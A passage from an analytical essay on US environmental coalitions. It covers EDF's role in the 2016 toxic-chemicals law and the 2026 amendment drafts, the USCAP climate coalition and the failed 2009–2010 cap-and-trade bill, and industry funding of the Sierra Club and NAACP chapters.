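| Deadlines | None for reviewing or restricting chemicals | Deadlines for both | About three years to evaluate a chemical and two more to restrict it, with extensions |
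| Existing state restrictions | Lapse once the EPA has ruled on the chemical | Survive if they predate a cut-off in 2015 | Survive if they predate 22 April 2016 |
| New state restrictions | None once the EPA has classed the chemical as high or low priority | None during the EPA's evaluation or after its final decision | Much as in 2015 |

The first three clauses moved towards what the bill's opponents had asked for in 2013. The text kept the word "unreasonable" but stopped the EPA from using costs to decide that a risk was acceptable. California kept Proposition 65. Industry kept most of what it wanted on new state laws, since a state generally cannot restrict a chemical while the EPA is evaluating it.

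EDF's influence may have gone beyond the 2013 text, since it may have privately asked for some of the same changes as the opponents. Udall's office also had its own reasons to make them, so the opponents can't be credited with every improvement. Still, EDF's account of how the bill improved suggests that pressure from outside its own camp helped. Denison said the 2015 revisions answered senators' concerns, and when the House and Senate reached their final agreement, EDF saluted the leadership of Boxer, who a year earlier had accused the chemical industry of writing the bill. Senators who held out for a better text could point to the groups that refused to endorse it.

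EDF's contribution is easier to see in the bill's survival. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome determined opposition in the Senate, and Republicans held only 54 seats in 2015, so the sponsors needed Democrats. Democrats who backed a bill that the American Chemistry Council liked were open to attack, as Udall found, and they could respond by pointing to the support of a large environmental group. Critics call this giving industry cover, while EDF's defenders would say it is how a bipartisan law gets passed. Both sides are describing the same help, but they disagree about whether the law was worth it.

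Montague warned that Congress could end up with a law "far worse than what we've got now", but he was wrong about the final law. Doa (2025), EDF's senior director for chemical policy, told a House subcommittee that the 1976 act had been ineffective and that the 2016 law had changed this in two main ways. The EPA now has to decide whether each new chemical is safe before it enters the market, and it has to evaluate existing chemicals based on people's combined exposure from all uses. EDF backed the law from the start, but the groups that opposed the 2013 bill now defend these provisions too.

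The claim that the law would not have passed without EDF is harder to support. Reformers had failed for eight years with bills that Republicans would not sponsor, which is good evidence that some compromise was necessary. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the Grant County Beat, the legislation had seemed to have little chance, and people on both sides credited Udall. Denison himself praised Udall for leading "the strangest group of strange bedfellows I've ever seen". Udall might have found another environmental group to vouch for the bill, and by 2015 he had three. EDF probably mattered most in 2013 and 2014, when it was nearly alone in backing the bill and the bill could easily have died.

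The history of the clauses fits the bargaining experiment fairly well. One group kept a deal within reach, and the others' hostility meant that industry had to concede more to get it. But EDF and its partners had not agreed to divide the work this way, and the coalition lost trust as a result. Montague ended by asking how future coalitions could tell in advance which members were likely to "sell them out at the last minute".

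### The old opponents in court

The 2016 law left the EPA to decide how to choose and evaluate chemicals, and in 2017 the first Trump administration issued rules that both sides of the old split considered too weak. EDF and Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families each sued. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not leave "legacy" uses out of its evaluations, such as asbestos insulation that is no longer sold but is still in buildings. The court turned away several other complaints. The groups now all had an interest in a strict reading of the law, whatever they had thought of the bill.

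Restrictions followed slowly. Doa counts five final rules in the two years before her testimony, on asbestos, trichloroethylene, methylene chloride, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. She calls them the first meaningful action on existing chemicals in 25 years. The rule on methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, was among the most important. The EPA estimated it would protect 15 million consumers and 900,000 workers.

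That rule has not survived. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the asbestos ban 35 years earlier, sided with companies that had challenged the rule. According to Bergeson's *The East Fork Decision* (2026), the judges found too little evidence behind the EPA's risk assessment and held that it did not meet the law's requirement to use the "best available science". Doa had called that requirement one of the 2016 law's significant improvements. It helps whichever side can persuade a court that the science is in its favour, and companies can spend heavily on that. The decision sends the rule back to the EPA. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, says people from the chemical industry now run the agency's chemicals office.

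### The 2026 rewrite

The 2016 law let the EPA charge companies fees, which pay for a quarter of its programme for reviewing new chemicals. That power was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and because only Congress could renew it, industry saw a chance to change the rest of the law. In September 2025, Chemical Processing's *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration* reported that more than 100 industry groups, including the American Chemistry Council, had written to congressional leaders with proposals. EDF's *COMING SOON*, a letter to journalists, called the expiring fee a "Trojan Horse" and argued that Congress could renew it in an ordinary spending bill.

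House Republicans released a draft bill to amend the law in January 2026, and Senate Republicans released their own on 26 February. *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, a comparison from the law firm Wiley, finds that the House draft would change many parts of the law, including the treatment of chemicals already on the market, while the Senate draft deals mainly with new ones. The Senate draft would also extend the law's fees for 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026).

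Industry complains that the EPA takes too long to review new chemicals and restricts nearly all of them. At a Senate Environment and Public Works Committee hearing on 4 March (*A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026), Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, said that getting a single new chip-making chemical to market could take up to 15 years of testing in the United States, while Europe and Asia gave approval in under three months. Richard Engler, a chemist and former EPA official who spoke for an industry coalition, compared new chemicals to sharks, which are a hazard but pose a risk only to swimmers near them. He said the EPA was making every swimmer use a cage. But a year earlier, Doa had said that the EPA had approved more than 3,600 new chemicals in eight years, and that companies caused most of the delays by sending in information late, so that staff sometimes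 had to redo a risk assessment up to five times. Engler disputes this and blames unclear terms in the law.

The details of the Senate draft alarmed environmental groups, and 156 organisations set out their objections in a letter of 9 March (Toxic-Free Future, 2026). The current law requires the EPA to protect the public from a new chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk, but the draft would require it to find that such a risk was "more likely than not". If the agency's scientists put the chance of serious harm from a new solvent at 30%, the EPA could restrict it today but would have to allow it under the draft. A chemical could also win approval because it was slightly less toxic than one already on sale. Doa had already objected to that idea because the older chemical would stay on the market, leaving two harmful products instead of one. The draft would also allow companies to submit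 their own risk assessments, checked by a reviewer they pay.

### The reunited opposition

This time EDF sided with its old partners. EDF's *New Proposal in Congress Would Gut Key Provisions* (2026) introduced the Alliance for Health and Safe Chemicals, a coalition of nearly 40 organisations. Its members include NRDC, EWG, Earthjustice, Safer States (which works with state campaigners) and Toxic-Free Future (which absorbed what remained of Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families). EDF's lobbying arm signed the 9 March letter alongside Greenpeace USA and dozens of local groups. It also joined about a dozen organisations in lobbying against the drafts on Capitol Hill, according to E&E News' *Health groups lobby against chemical law changes*.

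In July many of the same groups asked the Senate committee to hold another hearing before voting on any bill. In their letter, which Toxic-Free Future (2026) also published, they contrasted the hurry of 2026 with the process behind the 2016 law, which they described as careful, open and "fundamental to the improvement of TSCA". EWG signed the letter. In 2013 its president, Ken Cook, had said he did not know whether the Lautenberg–Vitter bill was "a retreat or a rout".

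As of early December 2026, neither draft had become law. On 2 September, President Trump signed a temporary spending bill that extended the EPA's power to collect fees to 11 December. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, writes that Congress chose to put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached. Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, writes that the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees but will probably not make larger changes. Aidala writes for Bergeson & Campbell, the firm that employs Engler, so this forecast does not come from the bill's opponents. It is unclear how much the alliance contributed to the delay, since an election year alone can stall a contested bill.

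### What changed between 2013 and 2026

EDF does not seem to have changed its methods. Its press release attacking the Senate draft ends, like its others, by describing EDF's "innovative private-sector partnerships". But the alternative to a new bill had changed. In 2013 it was a law that had hardly worked since 1991, so a group could reasonably think a flawed bill was better than none. In 2026 it was the 2016 law, which all the groups preferred to either draft. EDF had spent three years helping to pass that law, and Doa called it a "hard-fought bipartisan compromise" that Congress should not reopen.

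The drafts also offered environmental groups very little. The Lautenberg–Vitter bill gave the EPA new powers over existing chemicals and took powers away from the states. Whether a group found that exchange worthwhile depended on where its members lived and how far it trusted the EPA. The Senate draft of 2026 contained no comparable exchange. The alliance argued that the draft would weaken state protections, but preemption could not divide the members when none of them would gain anything in return. The one thing they wanted from Congress was the fees, which did not require a bargain with industry. Whitehouse told the March hearing that he was ready to support a simple renewal.

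Distrust of the EPA pushed the groups in the same direction. Several clauses in the Senate draft would leave important decisions to the agency, where, according to the letter of 9 March, former chemical industry lobbyists were making key decisions. A group that might accept more flexible rules from an EPA it trusted had no reason to accept them in 2026.

Since the 2016 law passed, the groups have not had to choose between a partial gain and no gain, so their unity does not show that they have settled the argument of 2013. That could change after January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees. Whitehouse has said he would look at a "package of real improvements", and the semiconductor industry wants a narrow exemption for chemicals it uses in small amounts inside sealed equipment. A bill that gave chip makers their exemption and the EPA more money and staff might well appeal to EDF,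 but groups whose members live near the factories could see it quite differently.

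## Energy: companies and environmental groups behind the 2009 climate bill

EDF had tried bargaining with industry on a larger scale before it backed the compromise toxics bill. In January 2007 it helped launch the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of environmental groups and large companies that asked Congress to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The partnership's proposals became the basis of the Waxman–Markey bill, which the House of Representatives passed in June 2009. The Senate gave up on climate legislation a year later without a final vote, and by then two of the partnership's three oil companies had left.

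### Who belonged and how they decided

By January 2009 USCAP had 26 corporate members, including the power companies Duke Energy and Exelon, the carmakers Ford and General Motors, the equipment maker Caterpillar, and the oil companies BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell. The five environmental members were EDF, NRDC, the Nature Conservancy, the World Resources Institute and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change. A sixth environmental group, the National Wildlife Federation, dropped out in early 2009. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol reports in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that members paid $100,000 a year and made their chief executives available for a long series of negotiations.

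The environmental groups had reasons to think this would work. EDF's president, Fred Krupp, had argued since 1986 that environmentalists should work with business, and in 1990 he had helped a Republican White House win a law against acid rain. That law let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and it cut pollution more, and at a lower cost, than expected. Krupp and his allies hoped to repeat the success with carbon dioxide. They knew that many Democrats from coal and oil states would vote against any limit, so they needed Republicans, and they assumed large companies could persuade some to vote for a bill.

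USCAP worked by consensus, which in effect gave every member a veto. Where members could not agree on a number, USCAP's *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009) gave a range, and each member could lobby for its preferred figure within that range. The *Blueprint* also made some proposals conditional on others. All the members supported an emissions limit for new coal plants, but only if Congress also paid companies to capture and store carbon dioxide, at an estimated $90 a ton for the first few projects.

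### From the blueprint to the House bill

The blueprint proposed a "cap and trade" system, in which the government issues a fixed number of permits each year, each good for one ton of emissions, and companies can trade them. Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tons and the government issues 80 permits to each. Cutting a ton costs the first station $10 and the second $50. If each cuts 20 tons, they spend a total of $1,200. If the first cuts 40 tons and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, the same reduction costs $400.

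The government can auction the permits or give them away. The cap on emissions is the same either way, so free permits mainly change who pays. Offsets are riskier for the climate. They let a company pay for a reduction outside the cap, such as protecting a tropical forest, instead of holding a permit. If nobody was going to cut the forest down, total emissions rise.

Democrats Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts used the blueprint as a foundation for their bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). The table compares the blueprint with the bill the House passed. The figures for the bill come from Holt and Whitney's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009) and the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2009).

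| Term | Blueprint, January 2009 | House bill, June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for US emissions in 2012, as a share of 2005 | 97–102% | 97% |
| Goal for 2020 | 80–86% | 80% |
| Goal for 2030 | 58% | 58% |
| Goal for 2050 | 20% | 17% |
| Yearly limit on offsets | 2 billion tons at first, up to 3 billion | 2 billion tons |
| Share of permits for local electricity and gas suppliers | About 40%, free | 39.5% in 2016, free |
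| Lowest auction price | About $10 a ton | $10 a ton in 2012 |

The bill resembles the blueprint too closely for it to be a coincidence. Where the blueprint gave a range, the bill set its national goals at the strict end, although its 2020 limit on the sources under the cap was slightly looser, at 83% of their 2005 emissions.

Under the bill, the government would have auctioned only about 16% of the permits in 2016 and given away the rest. Many of the free permits would have gone to local electricity and gas suppliers, which had to spend the value on holding down customers' bills or saving energy rather than pass it to shareholders. But energy-intensive manufacturers facing foreign competition would have received 13.4% of the permits, coal-fired generators that sell at market prices 3.5%, and oil refiners just over 2%. By 2030 the auctioned share would have risen to about 65%.

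The offset limit of two billion tons a year was very generous. It was more than a quarter of all US emissions in 2005, and more than the entire cut from 2005 levels that the bill sought by 2020. In an archived analysis, the EPA (2016) expected companies to stay below the limit, but estimated that permits would cost 89% more without offsets from abroad. USCAP had said openly in its blueprint that its targets were affordable only with plenty of offsets, and that with fewer, Congress would have to accept weaker targets to keep costs the same.

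### The groups outside

*USCAP Blueprint Chorus Sings Complex Tune to Half-Empty Caucus Room* (Handley 2009) collected some of the first attacks on the blueprint. A Greenpeace blog post was titled "CEOs Guilty of Crimes Against Humanity Seek A Plea Bargain". The US Climate Task Force shared USCAP's aim but wanted a carbon tax instead of tradable permits. Several environmental groups also objected to public money for coal plants that capture their carbon.

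Joe Romm, a climate writer at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued in ThinkProgress' *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan* that the blueprint was too weak to be the final law and that offering it as a starting point was "unilateral disarmament". He reasoned that the environmental groups had already compromised with industry and that Congress would make them compromise again. Romm later added a note saying that the bill had turned out better than he expected, though still far too weak to keep warming to 2°C. The table supports his later view of the targets. His original warning fits the free permits and other favours for coal better, since coal's supporters kept winning concessions as the bill moved through Congress.

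Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed the House bill as too weak. It passed on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats against and eight Republicans in favour. If those eight had voted no, it would have failed by nine votes. USCAP's supporters could argue that appealing to business and moderate Republicans had been necessary, although nobody has shown which votes, if any, the companies changed.

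### Companies on both sides

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, set out to stop the bill in the Senate. In August 2009 its president, Jack Gerard, wrote to the heads of member companies about "Energy Citizen" rallies planned in around 20 states. API would hire an events company and put a coordinator in each state, and members would supply the crowds from their employees, retirees and suppliers. Gerard asked them to keep the list of venues quiet because "we don't want critics to know our game plan".

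Someone gave the memo to Greenpeace. Greenpeace's US director, Phil Radford (2009), pointed out in an open letter to Gerard that BP, ConocoPhillips, Shell, General Electric and Siemens belonged to both API and USCAP. Most USCAP members also belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce or the National Association of Manufacturers, both of which the memo named as allies. Greenpeace had attacked USCAP's blueprint and opposed the House bill, but Radford defended the bill against API's claims about its cost.

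More than 3,000 people attended the Houston rally, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Energy and climate rallies*. An API spokeswoman said that Al Gore's climate group organised its supporters in the same way, and asked why it was wrong for the other side to do so. Her point about organising was reasonable, but the organisers presented the rallies as gatherings of citizens, and television viewers might not have known that the oil industry was paying for them.

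The memo is strong evidence of what API intended but weaker evidence about the companies that belonged to both groups. Common Dreams' *BP and Shell Warned to Halt Campaign Against US Climate Change Bill* (2009) reports that Shell told API it would not take part in the rallies. BP said that it was not directly involved, supported emissions trading, and was "highly unlikely" to leave API. Shell said it would argue for its position inside API, which is a reasonable defence of staying in a trade association that does many other things. But both companies kept paying dues, which helped fund a campaign against a bill they had helped to shape.

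Even a company that would prefer no climate law can gain from joining negotiations over a bill while belonging to a trade association that opposes it. Suppose a bill has a 50% chance of passing and would cost an oil company $200 million, an expected loss of $100 million. By joining the negotiations, the company gets the cost down to $150 million, but its support raises the bill's chances to 55%. The expected loss falls to $82.5 million. If the trade association then cuts the bill's chances to 45%, the expected loss falls to $67.5 million. The company can gain this way without having planned to deceive anyone. An environmental group in the same negotiations has accepted a weaker bill that is now less likely to pass.

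### BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar leave

On 16 February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar announced that they would not renew their USCAP memberships. ConocoPhillips (2010) said that the House bill and the Senate proposals put transport at a disadvantage, penalised American refineries and ignored natural gas, which emits less carbon than coal. A spokesman for BP, which like ConocoPhillips sold a lot of gas, told AFP that concessions to coal could leave demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years (*Companies leave US climate coalition*, 2010).

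The oil companies had some grounds for complaint. The USCAP blueprint made refiners responsible for the carbon in the fuel that motorists burn, and ConocoPhillips and BP had accepted this. But it also said that motorists should get enough help to keep the effect on them "generally proportionate" to the effect on electricity and gas customers. The House bill would have given local electricity and gas suppliers 39.5% of the permits in 2016 and refiners about 2%. In late 2009 the oil companies proposed that USCAP replace the refiners' obligation with a fee on fuel, but the partnership apparently never agreed.

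The three companies left on good terms, and USCAP thanked them for their "invaluable assistance". Shell and the power companies stayed, and USCAP had gained three other corporate members over the previous year. Inside Climate News suggested that USCAP might find it easier to take stronger positions, since it had fewer interests to reconcile.

On the day in April 2007 when ConocoPhillips joined the coalition and announced its support for mandatory limits, the investment firm Trillium Asset Management withdrew a shareholder resolution asking the company to invest more in low-carbon technology. When Inside Climate News asked in 2010 whether ConocoPhillips had lived up to expectations, Trillium's vice-president, Shelley Alpern, said, "No, quite the opposite." As in the privacy experiment, the company got the goodwill before it had to keep its promise, and here it could leave before Congress had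 settled the terms.

### Defeat in the Senate

John Kerry of Massachusetts introduced a Senate version in September 2009. A committee approved it on 5 November, but it then stalled behind health care reform. In December the Copenhagen climate conference ended without a binding treaty, and in January 2010 the Republican Scott Brown won a special election for a Senate seat in Massachusetts, leaving the Democrats with 59 seats. Kerry worked on a new bill with the Republican Lindsey Graham. Supporters hoped to win over senators from oil states with concessions to the industry, but the explosion of a BP rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April made such deals harder. In July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing a bill because no version could get near the 60 votes it needed.

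### Skocpol's diagnosis

Skocpol argued in 2013 that the partnership was unequal from the start. Companies could negotiate inside USCAP and fight the result through their trade associations, but the environmental groups could not campaign against the partnership's terms without causing it to collapse. The groups also wanted a law more than the companies did, and Krupp had built his career on deals with business, so they kept making concessions on free permits and offsets. When the companies failed to deliver enough votes in the Senate, the groups had few other options.

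Skocpol contrasts this with the campaign for health care reform, which passed in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now spent $47 million over two years connecting unions and community groups across the country. It wanted a public insurance plan but dropped that demand near the end and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest. Climate campaigners spent far more. Clean Energy Works, which supported the climate bill, put about $50 million into mass advertising alone, and Gore's group had $80 million to $100 million a year. But the money went mostly to experts, lobbyists and vague advertisements about jobs and energy security. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24% of people said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Local groups had little part in writing the bill and, in her view, little reason to fight for it.

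The contrast is useful, but it rests on two campaigns that differed in many ways. Skocpol admits that Washington insiders she interviewed dismissed the health coalition's work, so she partly inferred its influence. The health bill had also passed the Senate before Brown's victory, and its supporters could complete the legislation under a procedure that needed only a simple majority, while the climate campaigners still needed 60 votes.

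### Replies to Skocpol

Many environmentalists in Washington blamed the recession for the bill's failure. Skocpol answers that the House passed the climate bill and Congress passed health reform in the same bad economy. The recession therefore did not make a law impossible, but it may have hurt the climate bill more than health reform, because the climate bill would have raised energy prices. In a poll commissioned by API, opposition among people it called "policy influentials" rose from 40% to 63% after they heard claims about $4 gasoline and job losses. Because API chose the claims, the poll is weak evidence of informed opinion, but the message was probably more persuasive when unemployment was high.

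The Senate's 60-vote rule is a better explanation. Supporters had never come close to that number. Cap-and-trade bills got 43 votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008, when perhaps six absent senators would also have voted yes. Ten Democrats voted against the 2003 bill. If ten had done so in 2010, supporters would have needed 11 Republicans. Skocpol accepts that the 60-vote rule and the split among Democrats made failure unsurprising, but thinks they do not explain why Republican support disappeared altogether.

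Skocpol and her critics agree on much of why the bill failed. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* argues that the conservative movement had become more radical, that business no longer had the most influence in the Republican Party, and that very few people in Washington saw this coming. John McCain had co-sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005 and still supported the policy as a presidential candidate in 2008, but he too later abandoned it. In Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol complains that headlines presented her report as an attack on environmental groups when it had named Republican extremism as the problem. She and her critics differ mainly over whether a national network of supporters could have overcome that extremism. Such a network might have kept more Democrats behind the bill, but it seems unlikely to have won over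 11 Republicans in 2010.

Bill McKibben, a founder of the climate campaign 350.org, wrote in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a bill able to pass Congress was "at best half the battle", because a small carbon price would no longer do enough. Health reformers could accept half of what they wanted and seek the rest later, but delay makes climate change harder to stop. If McKibben was right, a coalition needed to know before it began to bargain how weak a bill it would accept.

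### Working with companies that can leave

The departures of February 2010 probably did not kill the bill. They came after Brown's election, when its prospects were already poor, and Myron Ebell, an opponent, said they showed that the companies recognized cap and trade was dead. If business had lost its influence over Republicans, the companies could not have supplied the votes even if they had stayed. The environmental groups had made concessions in return for influence the companies may not have had.

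Companies could leave USCAP easily, which still made the bargain worse for its environmental members. ConocoPhillips could help shape the text, win credit with investors, and leave when the terms turned against it. Greenpeace urged BP and Shell to quit API, but neither did, and neither seems to have lost its place in USCAP as a result. The environmental groups in USCAP had no campaign ready to punish a partner that left. Groups outside it might have supplied that threat, like the confrontational group in the privacy experiment, but they spent much of their effort attacking the blueprint, which they had good reason to dislike.

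A coalition cannot stop a company from changing its mind, and Congress does not allocate permits based on loyalty to a coalition. But USCAP's environmental members could have asked companies for more at the start, such as a public promise to oppose any trade association campaign against a bill based on the blueprint. Shell's refusal to join the rallies suggests that some companies would have agreed to part of this. Others would have stayed out, leaving the partnership with fewer well-known members to present to Congress. Since no Republican senator ultimately supported the legislation, losing a few companies might not have mattered much.

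## Energy: grants to some groups and a lawsuit against another

While BP and ConocoPhillips were complaining that the climate bill favoured coal over gas, people connected with another gas producer were funding a campaign against coal. They gave more than $26 million between 2007 and 2010 to the Sierra Club, the oldest and largest environmental group in the United States. Electric utilities gave much smaller sums to civil-rights organisations during disputes over rooftop solar panels. The pipeline company Energy Transfer instead sued Greenpeace for hundreds of millions of dollars.

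### Chesapeake's gifts to the Sierra Club

The gas producer was Chesapeake Energy, which relied heavily on fracking, a way of releasing gas by pumping water and chemicals into rock. Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* reports that most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The money went to Beyond Coal, a campaign the club had started in 2002 to stop new coal-fired power plants. Chesapeake stood to gain because a utility that cannot build a coal plant may well build a gas one. The club kept the source of the money secret.

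The club's executive director, Carl Pope, openly supported gas as a replacement for coal. In early 2008 he told a trade magazine that gas was the best of the fossil fuels, and in 2009 he travelled with McClendon to promote it.

Meanwhile, companies were preparing to drill in New York. In a resolution of 17 October 2009, which the Sierra Club has published, the club's branch there, the Atlantic Chapter, called on the state legislature to ban fracking in shale. The chapter argued that nobody had yet proved gas was better for the climate than coal once all the emissions from producing the gas were counted.

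The chapter's vice chair said in Dirt's *Local Sierra Club chapter says it received gag order over fracking* (2012) that the national club told the chapter to retract the resolution because it conflicted with national policy. A chapter delegation met members of the national board that November. According to the chapter's account in the Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), most of the board members knew very little about fracking, and the few who did insisted that good regulation could make it safe. Dow Jones' *Sierra Club's Pro-Gas Dilemma* had described the split in December 2009, more than two years before the public learned of the gifts.

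Michael Brune took over from Pope in March 2010. He came from the Rainforest Action Network, the confrontational group that had protested at Staples. In August he advised the board to end the donations and to turn down another $30 million, which he says Chesapeake had promised verbally. That was about a quarter of the club's annual budget, and the club had to cut staff without it. The board agreed and also barred gifts from all fossil fuel companies and their executives. Chesapeake says the decision to end the funding was mutual.

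The club did not disclose any of this for about a year and a half. When Brune told Time in February 2012, he said he was speaking out because President Obama had just praised gas drilling in his State of the Union address. Corporate Crime Reporter, a newsletter, suggests instead that its own questions prompted the disclosure. It had been asking the club about the money all that week, and it accuses the club of trying to mislead its members two days before Time's article appeared.

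### Did the money change the club's position?

The timing makes it look as if the donations influenced the club's policy. Its 2006 energy policy accepted gas from existing fields as a transitional fuel but opposed new onshore gas. In autumn 2009, after two years of donations, the national club proposed accepting shale gas if companies used "best practices". Brune's account in the Sierra Club's *Clean Energy* is more innocent. He writes that the board, relying on the best science of the time, had decided that gas might be necessary on the way to clean energy, and that the donations began in the same period. But he joined the club three years later, so he did not see those decisions being made.

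Other evidence suggests that money was not the main cause. Many environmentalists at the time thought gas was better than coal. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wrote in 2009 that careful regulation could address its drawbacks. The club's position also outlasted the donations. The board's chairman, Robin Mann, still called gas "a flawed but necessary transition fuel" in the September 2010 memo explaining why the club could no longer take the money. In June 2012 the board again declined to support statewide bans on fracking, according to a memo that Williams forwarded in *Ban fracking in California* (2012). The board eventually proposed a policy against fracking. Burger, writing for the Atlantic Chapter, says this followed a task force report on climate change, and that most other chapters had backed New York's call for a change.

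The donations therefore probably did not create the club's support for gas, but they may have affected how hard its leaders promoted gas and how they treated the chapters. Even if he sincerely believed in gas, a director hoping for another $30 million had a reason to tour with the donor and to discourage a chapter from trying to ban the donor's business. No document shows that the money had this effect, and Brune says the gift came with no strings attached. But because the club kept the gift secret, members in New York who were losing an argument over gas could not ask whether it had influenced their leaders.

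Chesapeake could benefit without changing the club's mind, because its money paid for more opposition to coal, which both wanted. The gifts still caused a funding split, because some of the club's members were fighting Chesapeake's industry. When the news came out, Brune expected many of those members to feel betrayed. The campaign continued without Chesapeake's money. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, openly gave it $50 million, but Brune and the board could not count on such a gift when they turned down the $30 million.

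### Utility donations and civil-rights groups

In 2009, a lobbying firm working for the coal industry sent out letters against the Waxman–Markey bill that seemed to come from a Virginia chapter of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the best-known civil-rights organisation in the United States. The NAACP's national office, which supported the bill, had to clarify its position. It then set up an environmental justice programme.

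But the NAACP's state and local chapters have a lot of autonomy, and several took money from electric utilities. In *NAACP Tells Local Chapters Don't Let Energy Industry Manipulate You*, a January 2020 New York Times investigation, Ivan Penn reports that Florida Power & Light gave the NAACP's Florida conference at least $225,000 between 2013 and 2017. The utility doubled its annual donation in 2014, when it was asking state regulators to restrict rooftop solar and weaken Florida's energy efficiency goals. That year the conference's president, Adora Nweze, published a newspaper essay supporting the weaker goals and opposing a solar rebate. A couple of months later the conference invoiced the utility for $50,000.

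Nweze told Penn that her staff wrote such articles, often by copying text from the utilities word for word. At the time, she reasoned that "if we wanted the money, we had to do it", though she also believed what utility executives told her about solar power. This is much better evidence that money changed a position than anything in the Sierra Club case, because it comes from the person who took the position and reflects badly on her. The evidence that the NAACP's support changed the outcome is weaker. The state commission cited the conference's comments when it cut the efficiency goals by about 90%, but it might have sided with the utilities anyway.

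Alton Drew, an attorney for the Florida conference, saw it differently from how Nweze later did. He told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that it was "insulting" to say civil-rights groups were "on the take" because they agreed with energy companies. He thought it was fair to ask whether minorities were being included in the growth of solar. Other civil-rights groups told the paper that attacking the policy behind that growth was misguided.

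Some of the industry's efforts went through consultants. Floodlight's *‘What corruption gets you’* describes how Joe Gibbons, a former Florida legislator who ran a group called the Energy Equity Alliance, tried in 2015 to persuade Nelson Johnson, a pastor in North Carolina, to stop promoting rooftop solar. Johnson, whose church had its own solar project, turned him down. On a leaked 2014 conference call of the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, a consultant mentioned a forthcoming report from the alliance a month before the alliance was formally set up. The institute paid the consultant's firm $750,000 in 2015. Gibbons denied receiving money from utilities.

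Floodlight also obtained a contract under which Alabama Power was paying a consultant nearly $1.5 million a year in 2018. His tasks included maintaining relations with the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which Martin Luther King Jr. had founded. Organisations controlled by the consultant's firm had paid $115,000 to the conference's president, Charles Steele, who opposed the expansion of rooftop solar in Arizona. Steele confirmed one payment and called it a contribution to civil-rights work. The consultant said it was "untrue and offensive" to suggest that his firm had deployed groups to take particular positions. The contract does not show whether Steele would have taken the same position without the money.

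### Do solar owners shift costs to poorer customers?

Gibbons told Johnson that people without solar panels subsidise people who have them. Utilities across the country made the same argument, which turned a dispute between utilities and solar owners into one between poor customers and rich ones. In 1991, Duchin had similarly suggested telling idealists that their position harmed another group. The utilities' argument could still be right even though it suited them, since they lose sales when customers make their own electricity.

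Utilities usually charge households for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) they use, at a price that covers fuel and fixed costs such as power lines. Under a common rule called net metering, households with solar panels receive credit at this full price for the electricity they send to the grid. They therefore pay less towards the fixed costs, even though they still use the grid at night.

Suppose a utility has 100,000 customers who each use 1,000 kWh a month at 15 cents per kWh, so each pays $150. Of the 15 cents, 5 cover fuel and 10 cover fixed costs. If one household installs panels that produce 600 kWh a month, it pays $90 less, but the utility saves only $30 on fuel, leaving $60 of fixed costs uncovered. The table shows what happens if the utility recovers that $60 from households without panels.

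| Households with panels | Monthly gap | Extra monthly cost for each other household |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60,000 | $0.61 |
| 5% | $300,000 | $3.16 |
| 20% | $1.2 million | $15.00 |

The result depends on how much the panels save the utility. Supporters of rooftop solar argue that panels also reduce the need for new power plants and lines. If each kWh from a roof saves the utility 12 cents instead of 5, the extra cost at 5% adoption falls from $3.16 to $0.95. If it saves more than 15 cents, households without panels save money. Economists can therefore disagree about which group subsidises the other even if they agree on the arithmetic.

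The Edison Electric Institute says it objects only to policies that overpay solar owners at other customers' expense. It cited a National Academy of Sciences study, which found that electricity prices remain fairly stable while few homes have panels but may rise as more install them. When Floodlight published its investigation, adoption was about 1% nationwide and below 5% in all but four states. At those levels, the study favours the utilities' opponents in most of the country, though the utilities have a better case in the few places where panels are common. Penn reports that many energy experts also dispute the claim that poorer customers lose, since efficiency programmes and cheaper panels can cut their bills too.

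The argument was therefore weak in Florida in 2014, where any shift in costs was probably small. It also did not justify what the utilities asked for. A regulator worried about poorer customers could reduce the credit for solar power or help those customers get panels. Florida's regulators instead cut the efficiency goals, which probably left poorer households with less help to lower their bills. The utilities had identified a real conflict of interest between customers, but they used it mainly to protect their own sales.

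### The NAACP's warning to its chapters

Nweze changed her mind after working with the national office on a 2017 report about pollution and low-income families in Florida. The report found that seven power plants disproportionately affected people of color. The Florida conference then reversed its position on solar power and energy efficiency, although by then the efficiency goals had been in force for about three years.

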